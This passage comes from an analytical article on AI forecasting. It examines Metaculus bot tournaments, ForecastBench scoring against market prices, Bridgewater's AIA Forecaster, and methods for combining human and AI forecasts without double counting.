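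The models may also have seen news published after the forecasts were due. Aitchison and colleagues aimed to supply only what was available by then, but they describe the cutoff for sources as the date each question resolved. If the models did see later news, the questions were easier than in the live tournament, and the models may have agreed more than they normally would.

Some developers already follow the same strategy. Nostreambot, which came 11th out of 173 in spring 2026 and was the highest-placed open-source bot, combines several leading models and includes Grok because its forecasts correlate less with the others'. But among the developers who answered the spring survey, bots that combined more than one model did no better than the rest (correlation −0.10, p = 0.535). Adding a much weaker model for variety can easily reduce accuracy more than the variety improves it, and Mantic's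 five models were unusually close in accuracy.

### What bot makers found about extremizing and caps

Many bots adjust a model's probability before submitting it. Some move it closer to 0% or 100%, which helps when the combined forecasts rest on separate evidence and hurts when they rest on the same evidence. Others keep it within a range, such as 5% to 95%.

After the spring tournament, Metaculus compared developers' answers about such choices with their bots' average Peer scores. The comparison covered up to 42 bots that had each forecast on at least 100 questions.

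| What the bot did | Correlation with score | p-value | Adjusted for 33 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremized its forecasts | −0.30 | 0.055 | 0.365 |
| Combined several forecasts | −0.19 | 0.236 | 0.557 |
| Capped its forecasts | −0.03 | 0.853 | 0.958 |
| Used explicit base rates | +0.02 | 0.907 | 0.958 |
| Checked similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 | 0.323 |

Metaculus tested 33 features, so one or two would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Four did, and extremizing wasn't one of them. None of the four was significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

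With 41 answers, a correlation of −0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.56 to 0.01. This interval makes a large benefit from extremizing unlikely among these bots, but it doesn't show that extremizing caused the lower scores. Developers who extremize may also make other changes that lower their scores. The survey also overrepresented prize winners, because Metaculus required them to answer. Of the bots in the survey, 62% had won a prize, compared with 28% of participating developers overall.

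The developers' own accounts mostly support this. One developer came 20th in fall 2025 with a simple bot that used three model forecasts and no extremizing. For spring, the developer added extremizing, blended in Metaculus users' forecasts, expanded the research and made the bot refuse to answer when it found too little. The bot dropped to about 63rd. The developer blamed untested complexity, and suspected that the combination of extremizing and blending had introduced correlated biases. Because so many things changed at once, the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from extremizing.

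Two other developers tried extremizing and removed it. One of them also tried making forecasts more cautious and concluded that fixed adjustments in either direction did more harm than good. But another developer found it valuable to adjust the model's answers afterwards, and one whose bot improved on its fall result kept extremizing as an adjustable setting. Nobody reported a controlled comparison.

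The mixed results make sense given how bots produce forecasts. Metaculus' own bots give one model the same question five times and combine the answers. All five answers draw on the same news and training, so they contain little separate evidence for extremizing to recover.

Capping bots' near-certain forecasts looks harmless in the survey, but the estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from about −0.33 to 0.28. The value of a cap depends on how often those forecasts are right. Lowering a 99% forecast to 95% lowers the score by 2.5 points per question on the head-to-head scale if such events happen 99% of the time, but raises it by 4.1 if they happen only 95% of the time. The two forecasts do equally well if the events happen about 97.5% of the time.

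A developer would need hundreds of a bot's near-certain forecasts to tell whether they come true more or less often than 97.5% of the time, and a single tournament provides far fewer. This may be why developers disagree about capping forecasts. One thought many bots would benefit from caps, while another let a bot forecast as low as 0.1% and as high as 99.9% and noticed little difference.

Another approach is to limit how far the model can move from a base rate. One developer built a library of base rates for different types of question, gave the model the relevant one before it saw any news, and capped the adjustment. The developer considered this the most useful part of the system. Among the bots surveyed, though, those that used explicit base rates did no better than the others, so the approach may have worked only because this developer applied it carefully.

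The same developer warned against relying on tests with old questions, because a bot that searches the internet can find the answers even if its model never saw them in training.

### What the score leaves out

Metaculus has published calibration curves for a bot team at least once. In an earlier tournament, the bots beat the Pros by the most on five questions where the Pros had given a probability above 89% or below 11% and been wrong. Metaculus plotted both teams' forecasts in five groups to see whether the Pros were generally overconfident. Its *AI Forecasting Benchmark* announcement for early 2025 lists calibration among the things the series evaluates. But the main analysis of the spring 2026 tournament, the first in which the bots nearly caught up, has no calibration curve.

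The head-to-head score can't replace one. Suppose the Pros are perfectly calibrated and say 90% or 10% on every question, and consider two bot teams:

- The first team sorts the questions just as well but is too cautious, and says 70% or 30%. It scores about −11.6.
- The second team is perfectly calibrated but has less information, so it can only reach 84% or 16%. It scores about −11.5.

Recalibration would bring the first team level with the Pros but would not help the second. Both scores are close to the −12.08 that the team of all 274 bots scored in summer 2026. That team may have been badly informed, or its median may have been too close to 50%. If the median was too close to 50%, extremizing could correct this, even though it seems not to help individual bots. The top ten's near-zero score is ambiguous in the same way, because that team may have had better information than the Pros but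 worse calibration.

A calibration curve for a single tournament would be rough. The Pros and bots shared 63 yes-or-no questions in spring, so splitting them into five groups would leave 12 or 13 in each. If a perfectly calibrated team forecast 80% for every question in a group, the share of events that happened would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Using all of the roughly 165 yes-or-no questions in the bots' tournament would reduce this to about 7 points, but Metaculus used most of those questions to choose the team.

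Pooling several tournaments would give a clearer calibration curve, but it would describe a team that no longer exists, because Metaculus picks a new top ten each season and developers can switch models partway through. One developer switched to Claude Opus 4.6 in spring and found the new model overconfident. A correction fitted to the old model's forecasts would not have accounted for that.

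## ForecastBench and market prices: does AI add to what a crowd already knows?

Metaculus hides its Pros' forecasts from the bots, but ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs, shows entrants a human crowd's forecast on half of the questions. This is either a recent prediction market price or the combined forecast of a similar crowd. An AI system can therefore get a good score either by forecasting well or by copying the crowd.

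In July 2026, FRI reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. But copying market prices would have matched or beaten three-quarters of the ForecastBench leaderboard. The best evidence that AI can improve on a market price comes from a test of a different system, Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, on past events, where the improvement was about 4%.

### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

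*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) has two types of question. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Dataset questions come from templates filled in with public data. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Each dataset question asks for forecasts at up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

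FRI fixes the questions ten days before forecasts are due, and entrants see the market price from that day. In the first round, in July 2024, the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.096. The public's median scored 0.121 and the best model, which had seen the prices, scored 0.122. (The superforecasters' score makes the 0.514 that Byun and Wilder reported for human experts on ForecastBench questions look even more like a data error.)

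AI systems now answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024, so FRI adjusts for difficulty. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If $p_i$ is the forecast, $m_i$ is that price and $y_i$ is the outcome, the adjusted score is

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(p_i-y_i)^2-(m_i-y_i)^2\right]$$

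A score of zero means the forecaster did as well as the price, and a negative score means they did better. Dataset questions have no price, so FRI estimates their difficulty from how well other forecasters did on them.

The leaderboard converts this into a Brier Index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100:

$$\text{Brier Index} = 100\left(1-\sqrt{A+C}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the average difficulty of all the market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) showed that this makes comparisons of the index over time misleading. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their adjusted score on market questions (−0.0173) hadn't changed. The index fell because markets had done worse on the newer questions, which raised $C$ by 37%. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment, the company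 that sells superforecasters' forecasts, correctly reported a lead of 80.3 to 75.8 over the nearest AI, but those figures can't be compared with later ones.

### The July 2026 result

The top system in July came from the company Cassi AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, it works in several steps:

1. It breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
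2. It retrieves recent material and removes whatever is irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several models make forecasts.
4. Another language model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

FRI tested whether each leading system was as accurate overall as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI systems, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind system, so none of the differences was statistically significant. Cassi was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. FRI considers market questions the better test of judgment, because AI has an advantage at looking up data and calculating base rates.

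As with the twelve-model crowd, failing to find a difference doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. The confidence intervals that Dominus calculated imply a standard error of about 0.012 for this difference of 0.0047. Cassi could be about 0.03 better than the superforecasters or 0.02 worse, and 0.02 is more than the superforecasters' advantage over the market.

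FRI gives similar warnings. It last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, and the statistical method linking those forecasts to today's questions becomes less reliable with time. The results could also change as more questions resolve. FRI says they are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI being ahead.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared a week later. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but its objections can be checked.

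Its main complaint is that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline still dates from July 2024. That is true, and no adjustment for difficulty can show how well superforecasters would do now. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds one superforecaster's related worry that, with new systems entering every two weeks, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

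Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The complaint about teamwork is overstated, because Karger and colleagues gave 39 superforecasters nine days and, about halfway through, let them see each other's forecasts and reasons and discuss every question. Still, each question got only eight forecasts on average, and a few days of discussion is much less than the year that the Good Judgment Project's elite teams spent together. As for updating, the AI systems also submit one forecast and can't revise it. ForecastBench therefore compares first forecasts reasonably fairly, but it doesn't measure who is better at following a question for months.

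Some market questions are also easier than you might expect from the name. Good Judgment cites one that asked whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, which a sports database could help answer.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions as evidence that superforecasters can see where markets are wrong. The AI in that test did about as well as the market, and its explanations indicated that it had relied heavily on market-based forecasts. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score by only 0.006 if the event happens and worsens it by 0.15 if it doesn't.

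In November 2026, Good Judgment scored its own superforecasters against Polymarket on 16 US Senate races. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the market, assuming the Democrat would win the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters had given Democrats a better chance than the market did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and all four won. But polling errors tend to run in the same direction across states, so 16 races on one night provide much less evidence than 16 unrelated events.

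A new human baseline would tell us more than any of these comparisons. FRI planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December. On November 19, after talking to people at FRI, Alexander (2026) still cited the July result in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

The new round may also measure something different from the old one. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI for research and analysis. If the superforecasters use AI in the new round, their score will measure how well skilled people forecast with AI rather than without it, and their errors may resemble the AI systems' errors more than they did in 2024.

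### What copying the price would score

A forecaster who submits the market price unchanged adds nothing to what the crowd already knows. Dominus calculated the score this forecaster would get, called it the copier line, and compared the scores on the leaderboard with it.

Dominus also tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to estimate how much luck could have changed its adjusted score, then corrected for running 527 tests at once, allowing about 5% of the reported findings to be false alarms. On this test, 442 entries did worse than the market price and none did better.

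Dominus describes 442 forecasters as scoring worse than the price they were shown, but the adjusted score compares forecasts with the price on the day they were due, ten days after the one in the prompt. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. So entrants without live data had to beat a price they had never seen. FRI told Dominus that it uses the newer price because entrants on the main leaderboard can have search tools. The 527 entries also seem to include some of FRI's own runs in which the model saw no price.

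The copier line already allows for the age of the price. Copying the price in the prompt would have earned a Brier Index of 70.9 in August, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries (75%) scored no higher. Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The count of 204 out of 273 includes no test of statistical significance, but it is a fairer summary than 442 out of 527.

The finding that "none beat it" is also weaker than it sounds. With a correction for 527 tests, a single winner would need a p-value below about 0.0001, but 2,000 resamples can't produce one below 0.0005. As described, the procedure could have found winners only if at least six entries all did extremely well.

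Without the correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the newer price. Dominus argues that the correction isn't needed for these two entries because other people had already singled them out. That argument is sound for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard from the start, but it is weak for Cassi. FRI singled Cassi out for its high score on mostly the same questions, and part of that score is probably luck. Cassi's results on new questions would be a much better test.

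FRI runs its own models both with and without the market price, which shows how much of a good score can come from the price. Without it, the models' median Brier Index was 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have got by copying the price. On average, then, the models' changes made the forecasts less accurate than the price itself. The twelve-model study found a similar pattern with GPT-4 and Claude 2, where a plain average with the human median was more accurate than the models' own revisions.

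It is harder to tell whether a particular system copies the market price. FRI found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. If those prices had a standard deviation of 35 points, the forecasts would typically have been within about 4 points of a straight-line function of the price. One anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard was within half a point of the market on 67% of questions. But half of the market questions have prices within 5 points of 0% or 100%, where two people could easily give the same forecast, such as 1%, without seeing each other's.

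### Beating a price and adding to it

A forecaster can do worse than the market and still know something that the market doesn't. Suppose a platform starts from the price $m$ and moves some fraction $w$ of the way towards an AI's forecast $p$. The fraction that gives the best Brier score is

$$w^* = \frac{E[(y-m)(p-m)]}{E[(p-m)^2]}$$

The numerator is positive if the outcome tends to differ from the price in the same direction as the AI does. Combining the AI's forecast with the price improves on the price when $w^*$ is above zero, but the AI alone beats the price only when $w^*$ is above one half. The copier line tests the second, harder condition, so a system that falls below the line could still warrant 30% of the weight in a combined forecast.

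Vaticinus Research, which also develops forecasting systems, tested the easier condition in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026). The researchers took about 371,000 market forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds. They fitted a formula that predicts outcomes from the price, then measured how much its log score improved when they added a model's forecast.

The average improvement was about 0.001, after correcting for the apparent gain from adding any variable in a small sample. That is like raising the probability assigned to what happened from 70% to 70.07%. Models from 2026 added no more than models from 2024. Superforecasters in the 2024 round added about 0.09, which is like going from 70% to 76.6%.

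The result for the models is based on a lot of data, but the result for people is based on 23 superforecasters and 56 questions. The model forecasts came mostly from FRI's standard runs, which used simple prompts and often included no news. Without current news, a model is unlikely to add information that traders don't already have. Systems from outside teams, which can do their own research, added slightly more, but Vaticinus Research considers that difference fragile.

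### How the AIA Forecaster works

The investment firm Bridgewater built a system that does much more research. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten AI agents work on each question separately. Each decides what to search for, reads the results, searches again if necessary, and makes a forecast.

Another AI agent, the supervisor, then looks for points on which the ten disagree, such as how often similar events have happened. It runs new searches to settle them and proposes a revised forecast. The system uses the revision if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and otherwise keeps the average of the ten forecasts.

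The extra searches matter. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read the ten forecasts and write its own without searching, it scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average, which scored 0.1140. The model gave too much weight to outliers.

The last step is Platt scaling, a common way to recalibrate probabilities:

$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} = a\,\log\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

Analysts usually fit $a$ and $b$ to resolved questions. Alur and colleagues instead set $b$ to zero and $a$ to $\sqrt 3$ (about 1.73), which Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022. This moves a 60% forecast to 67% and an 80% forecast to 92%. With $b$ at zero, Platt scaling is a form of extremizing. When applied to an average of log-odds, it is the same formula that Satopää, Baron and colleagues used on the Good Judgment Project's forecasts.

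The table shows scores on the questions that superforecasters answered in ForecastBench's first round.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten agents | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor's revisions | 0.1125 |
| Whole system, with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

Alur and colleagues give 0.1076 for the whole system and seem to give the same figure for scaling the plain average, so it isn't clear how much the supervisor still contributes after scaling.

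Scaling improved the average by 0.0064, more than either of the other steps. It never changes the order of the forecasts, so the whole improvement came from better calibration. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example by saying 60% when 85% would be right, and suspect that training on human feedback causes this. Hedging explains why scaling helped better than separate evidence does, because the ten agents share a model and much of their news.

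A different model may need the opposite correction. Douven's models, which couldn't search, made forecasts that were too extreme, and the Metaculus bots that extremized tended to score slightly worse than the rest. Even for the AIA Forecaster, the size of the correction was hard to learn from other questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted the correction to an older set of questions, they got a score of 0.1104 and kept only a little over half of the gain.

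Scaling would have helped the superforecasters too. The best value of $a$ for their median forecast was 1.72, almost the same as the one the AI used. Alur and colleagues report that the AI stayed ahead when they scaled both.

### How strong is 0.108 against 0.111?

The AI's lead over the superforecasters was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Alur and colleagues describe the test as having 498 questions, but Karger and colleagues explain that these are forecasts on no more than 200 questions, because each dataset question counts once for every resolution date. If the number of protests in Niger is unusually high after 30 days, it may well still be high after 90, so the real uncertainty is larger than the p-value reflects.

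The lead also came entirely from dataset questions. On the 76 market questions, the AI scored 0.0753 and the superforecasters 0.0740. At least 19 of those 76 were apparently still unresolved in August 2026, so their 2025 scores must have come from comparing forecasts with a later market price.

Testing on past events creates another problem, because a search engine can return pages that reveal the answer. One search about a company's share price in July 2024 returned the price from July 2025. Alur and colleagues estimate that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. When they replaced forecasts with 50% on the questions where they most suspected a leak, the score hardly changed (from 0.1159 to 0.1166).

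This is reassuring but not conclusive. In a manual check, the leak detector caught only 16 of 25 leaks. Small leak rates also add up when ten agents search separately. If each agent made three searches and leaks were independent, about 39% of questions would have at least one leak. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would lower this figure.

A live test avoids leaks altogether. In August 2025, the system forecast open prediction markets without seeing their prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.1002 and the market price scored 0.1111. Alur and colleagues say that 64 markets are too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's. The standard error of the difference was probably close to 0.02, almost twice the difference. Without search, the system scored 0.3609, far worse than always forecasting 50%.

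For 1,750 markets that were still open, the mean squared gap between the forecasts and the market prices was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without. The researchers take the smaller gap as a sign of better forecasts. That is reasonable for a system that can't see the price, but it would be a bad general measure because a system that copied every price would get a perfect score.

### Combining the AI with the price

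Alur and colleagues also tested whether the AI's forecasts add information to the market price. They made forecasts at five dates for each of 322 heavily traded markets on politics, economics and technology, then found the best weights for combining the AI's forecasts with the price.

| Questions | AI alone | Price alone | Combined | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 heavily traded markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
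| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

On the heavily traded markets, the AI did worse than the price, but combining the two did better than either. The formula for $w^*$ implies that, with a weight of 0.33 and these scores, the AI and the price typically differed by about 21 percentage points. The typical gap in the live test was 23 points. With differences this large, the AI can correct the market fairly often, even if it is wrong more often than the market is.

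On the ForecastBench questions, adding the market price to the AI's forecast made the forecast slightly worse. This version of the AI seems to have already had the price in its prompt, since it scored 0.085 without the price. The price had therefore already improved the forecast, and counting it again with a weight fitted to 76 questions mostly added noise. Alur and colleagues instead conclude that the price added no information beyond the AI's forecast.

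The gain on the heavily traded markets is the most direct evidence in this dispute that AI can improve on a crowd, but it's less certain than the published interval for the weight (0.12 to 0.47) implies. The interval is calculated as if all 1,610 forecasts were independent, although they concern only 322 outcomes. In the worst case, the five forecasts for each market carry no more information than one, and the interval would be more than twice as wide and include zero.

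Leaks are a particular danger here, because an AI that has accidentally read the answer looks the same as one that knows more than the market. At a weight of 0.33, though, leaks would have to reveal the answers to about 8% of the questions to explain the whole gain. A live test with several hundred markets could rule out this explanation.

### When AI traders help set the price

A platform that combines an AI's forecast with a market price counts AI opinion twice if AI traders have already moved the price. Such platforms usually treat the price as a separate, human opinion, but that assumption is becoming less safe. According to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by Scott Alexander, founders of AI forecasting companies report making money by trading on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket.

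This is an inference, as no study seems to have measured how much AI traders affect these prices. The arithmetic is simple, however. Suppose the price gives a weight of $s$ to an AI's forecast and $1-s$ to human traders. If a platform then gives the same AI a weight of $w$ and the price the rest, the AI's total weight is

$$w + (1-w)s$$

With $s = 0.3$ and $w = 0.25$, the AI ends up with 47.5% of the weight, nearly twice what the platform intended.

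The harm from counting the AI twice depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose the human traders' average has a noise variance of 1, the AI's forecast has a variance of 3, and the two are independent. The best weight for the AI is then 25%, which gives a variance of 0.75. A price that already includes the AI at 30% is close to that, at 0.76. If the platform then adds the AI again at 25%, the variance rises to 0.95, so it would have done better to leave the price alone. If the AI were as accurate as the human traders, the extra weight would do little damage.

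Extremizing makes double counting worse because it treats agreement between the price and the AI as separate evidence, even when the same AI helped set the price. The weight on the AI's forecast would shrink as AI traders moved the price, but only if it were refitted to recent questions.

AI traders could also affect ForecastBench, because it scores everyone against market prices. If AI traders make prices more accurate, beating the market by 0.02 is harder in 2026 than it was in 2024. The adjusted scores would then understate how good today's systems are compared with the 2024 superforecasters. Manipulated or thinly traded markets would have the opposite effect. Collecting new superforecaster forecasts on the same questions the AI systems answer would avoid the problem, since both would be compared with the same prices.

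## What the cases imply for collecting and combining forecasts

To keep a crowd calibrated while its members use AI, a platform needs to know what each forecaster saw, how correlated the forecasters' errors are, and whether the combined forecasts match how often events happen. Few of the experiments and tournaments measured all three.

| Case | AI's role | Who saw whose forecast | How forecasts were combined | Diversity measured? | Aggregate calibration measured? |
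|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project | None | Teammates saw each other's | Weighted average, extremized | Noise and information, for individuals | For individuals |
| SAGE | Adviser and crowd member | Some people saw the machine's | Weighted average, extremized | Yes | No |
| 991-person chatbot trial | Adviser | Each person had a chatbot | Median | No | No |
| Twelve-model crowd | Replacement | Two models later saw the human median | Median | No | Yes, on 31 questions |
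| Spiro's Metaculus study | Possible adviser | AI use unknown | Median | Between models | Average error only |
| Byun and Wilder's tests | Crowd member | People and AI answered separately | Fitted weights | Yes | No |
| Metaculus tournaments, 2026 | Replacement | Pros saw each other's; bots saw neither | Median | No | Only for an earlier bot team |
| ForecastBench | Replacement | AI saw market prices on half the questions | Entries scored separately | Against the price, for some entries | Not part of the score |

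The 991-person trial and Ming's pilot study measured only accuracy. The headline results of ForecastBench and the 2026 Metaculus tournaments are also accuracy scores.

Newer designs have the same gap. Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Forecasting Across Large Human Groups*, used AI agents as go-betweens to connect 25 to 30 basketball fans in a five-minute discussion of each game. The groups picked correctly against the betting spread in 62% of 50 games, which coin tosses would match or beat about 6% of the time. Picks have no probabilities attached, so the result doesn't measure calibration. The study compared the groups with betting odds and Polymarket, but not with fans who talked without the AI agents.

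### Recording a forecast before showing the AI's

In independent-first elicitation, a person enters a forecast privately, then sees the AI's forecast, and can then enter a revised one. The platform stores both numbers, so it can calculate how much weight the person gave the AI:

$$w = \frac{\text{revised forecast} - \text{first forecast}}{\text{AI forecast} - \text{first forecast}}$$

Someone who moves from 60% to 65% after seeing an AI forecast of 80% has given the AI a weight of 25%. Without first forecasts, SAGE's researchers could estimate only an average weight. A platform that has them can find out who follows the AI, on which topics, and whether following it makes them more accurate. (The ratio is unreliable when the AI's forecast is within a few points of the person's own.)

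A first forecast is independent only if the person hasn't already asked a chatbot, and in 2026 many people will have. Platforms should therefore also log AI use, including which model and version each person used, whether they used it before or after their first forecast, and whether it gave them a probability or only facts. If two people copy the same AI's probability, the second forecast adds no new information, whereas two people who used the AI to look up the same poll have only that piece of evidence in common. Self-reports will be incomplete, so it may help to build an assistant into the platform and record what it shows people.

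The best evidence for collecting forecasts independently comes from Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (2020), researchers worked with the site to restrict what users could see, for randomly selected stocks and users. Independent forecasts produced a more accurate consensus, and from November 2015 Estimize hid other people's forecasts from its users. Randomized tests on working platforms are rare in this field, but this one restricted access to other people's forecasts, not to an AI's.

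Independent-first elicitation also has a drawback. People who have committed to a number may be reluctant to change it, even when the AI's forecast reflects important information they lack, so their revised forecasts could be less accurate than if they had seen the AI's forecast from the start. A platform can accept some of this loss of accuracy if it has a good way to combine the first forecasts with the AI's.

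### When people see each other's forecasts

Researchers disagree about whether sharing forecasts harms a crowd. The best-known experiment suggesting that it does is reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). In it, 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. They worked in groups of twelve and answered each question five times. Between answers they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers, depending on the question. They were paid only for accuracy, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

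Seeing others' answers greatly reduced the spread within each group without significantly reducing the group's error. The right answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so counting outwards from the middle, it typically took one more answer on each side to enclose it. Yet the students became more confident. The worry for a platform is that someone who looks only at how closely the forecasts agree would trust them more after the discussion than before.

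Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, points out that the same result means individuals became more accurate on average. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the average member's error must fall if the spread shrinks and the group's error stays the same. Becker also argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect the improvement in group accuracy that theory predicts.

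Becker's own experiment had 1,360 participants, who estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food. Most were in networks of 40 and saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, then revised their own answers twice. In decentralized networks, everyone had the same number of connections. In centralized networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. A control group revised its answers without seeing anyone else's.

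In the decentralized networks, the spread of answers fell by 43%, but the average person's error also fell by 23% and the error of the group's mean fell by 10%. The control group's mean didn't improve significantly. The networks probably improved because people who were further from the truth changed their answers more, even after Becker allowed for how far their answers were from their neighbors' answers. This gave accurate people more influence.

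The centralized networks showed no reliable improvement. The group followed the central person, with a correlation of 0.92 between the group's movement and that person's initial distance from the group. The error of the mean fell by 43% when the central person's answer pulled the group towards the truth, but the group became less accurate when that answer pulled it the other way.

An AI that everyone consults is in much the same position as Becker's central person. It may well be better informed than a random participant, but it also gains further influence because it usually doesn't move towards the crowd in return. Suppose people give an unchanged AI forecast a weight of 14%, as SAGE's volunteers did, each time they update. After five updates, only $0.86^5 = 47\%$ of their original distance from the AI remains, although they have learned nothing new since the first. This is another reason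 to keep the first forecast. An AI that consistently leans towards Yes would also pull the crowd away from the truth in this way on most events that don't happen.

Centralized influence can be useful when some people's answers are far off. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people. When the first estimates had a long tail of very large values, groups did better with centralized influence because it limited the damage from those values. Decentralized groups did better when the estimates were spread more evenly around a center.

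The 991-person chatbot trial fits this pattern, since much of the benefit came from a question about Bitcoin's hash rate that many people had badly misunderstood. Probability forecasts can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, so a shared adviser has fewer very large errors to prevent. Almaatouq and colleagues studied only numerical estimates, so their results may not carry over to probabilities unchanged.

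### The biorisk panel

Forecasts can converge because people learned something or because they copied each other, and it is often impossible to tell which. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The survey was about a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and the internet and the rest with only the internet.

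The panel's median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. The superforecasters' median was 16%, the virologists' was 40%, and the biosecurity experts' was in between, so all three groups overestimated.

The panel also forecast the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. At first, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of the 77 panelists answered again after seeing the trial results and each other's forecasts. The range was much narrower, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

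The trial results were real evidence, so some convergence was reasonable. But the panelists saw both the trial results and the other forecasts before revising, so the survey can't separate their effects. Asking for a revision after each would have separated them with little extra effort. Outcomes won't soon show whether the convergence was justified either, because a calibrated forecast of 0.2% and a badly inflated one will both usually be followed by no outbreak.

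### Counting a shared AI once

Suppose five people start at 50%, find independent evidence, and each reach 60%. An AI with separate evidence forecasts 80%. In odds, each person is at 1.5 to 1 and the AI is at 4 to 1. Someone who fully adds the AI's evidence to their own multiplies these odds, gets 6 to 1, and reports 85.7%. If all five do this, the platform receives five forecasts of 85.7%.

| Method | Odds | Combined forecast |
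|---|---|---|
| Average the five reports | 6 to 1 | 85.7% |
| Treat the five reports as independent | $6^5$ = 7,776 to 1 | over 99.9% |
| Count each person and the AI once | $1.5^5 \times 4$ = 30.4 to 1 | 96.8% |

The average is too cautious because it uses only one person's worth of human evidence. Multiplying all five reports counts the AI five times. If the platform knows the AI's forecast, it can remove the four extra copies. With $L_i$ as the log-odds of each person's report, $\bar L$ as their mean and $A$ as the AI's log-odds, the right total for $n$ people is

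$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i - (n-1)A = A + n(\bar L - A)$$

The right-hand side is a form of extremizing, but it moves the average away from the AI's forecast instead of away from 50%. If everyone has seen an AI forecast of 80% and their own forecasts average 75%, their own evidence points towards No, so the combined forecast should be lower than 75%.

This correction is dangerous when people have only partly adopted the AI's forecast. Suppose each of the five gives the AI half weight on the log-odds scale and reports 75%. A platform that assumes full adoption and removes four copies of the AI gets odds of $3^5/4^4$, or 48.7%, when the right answer is still 96.8%. With the first forecasts on record, it wouldn't need to guess. It could multiply the odds of the five original forecasts and the AI's. (If the starting point isn't 50%, it also has to avoid counting the base rate six times.)

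The 96.8% figure assumes that nobody's evidence overlaps. If the five people had all read the same article, the right answer would be 85.7%, which is what the plain average gives. If the AI's forecast had already accounted for that article too, the right answer would be 80%. Reporting over 99.9% when 85.7% is right adds about 0.02 to the expected Brier score but about 0.87 to the expected log loss, so double counting is a much bigger concern for a platform that uses log scores.

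In practice, a platform would estimate the overlap from results. It could fit one weight for the people's average first forecast and another for the AI's forecast, both in log-odds, as Yáñez and colleagues did for judgments about neuroscience abstracts. In the example, the right weight on the people's average is 5 if their evidence is independent and 1 if it is identical.

### Asking people to predict each other's answers

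Fitting weights requires resolved questions. Some methods instead estimate how much information people share by asking each person what they think others will say.

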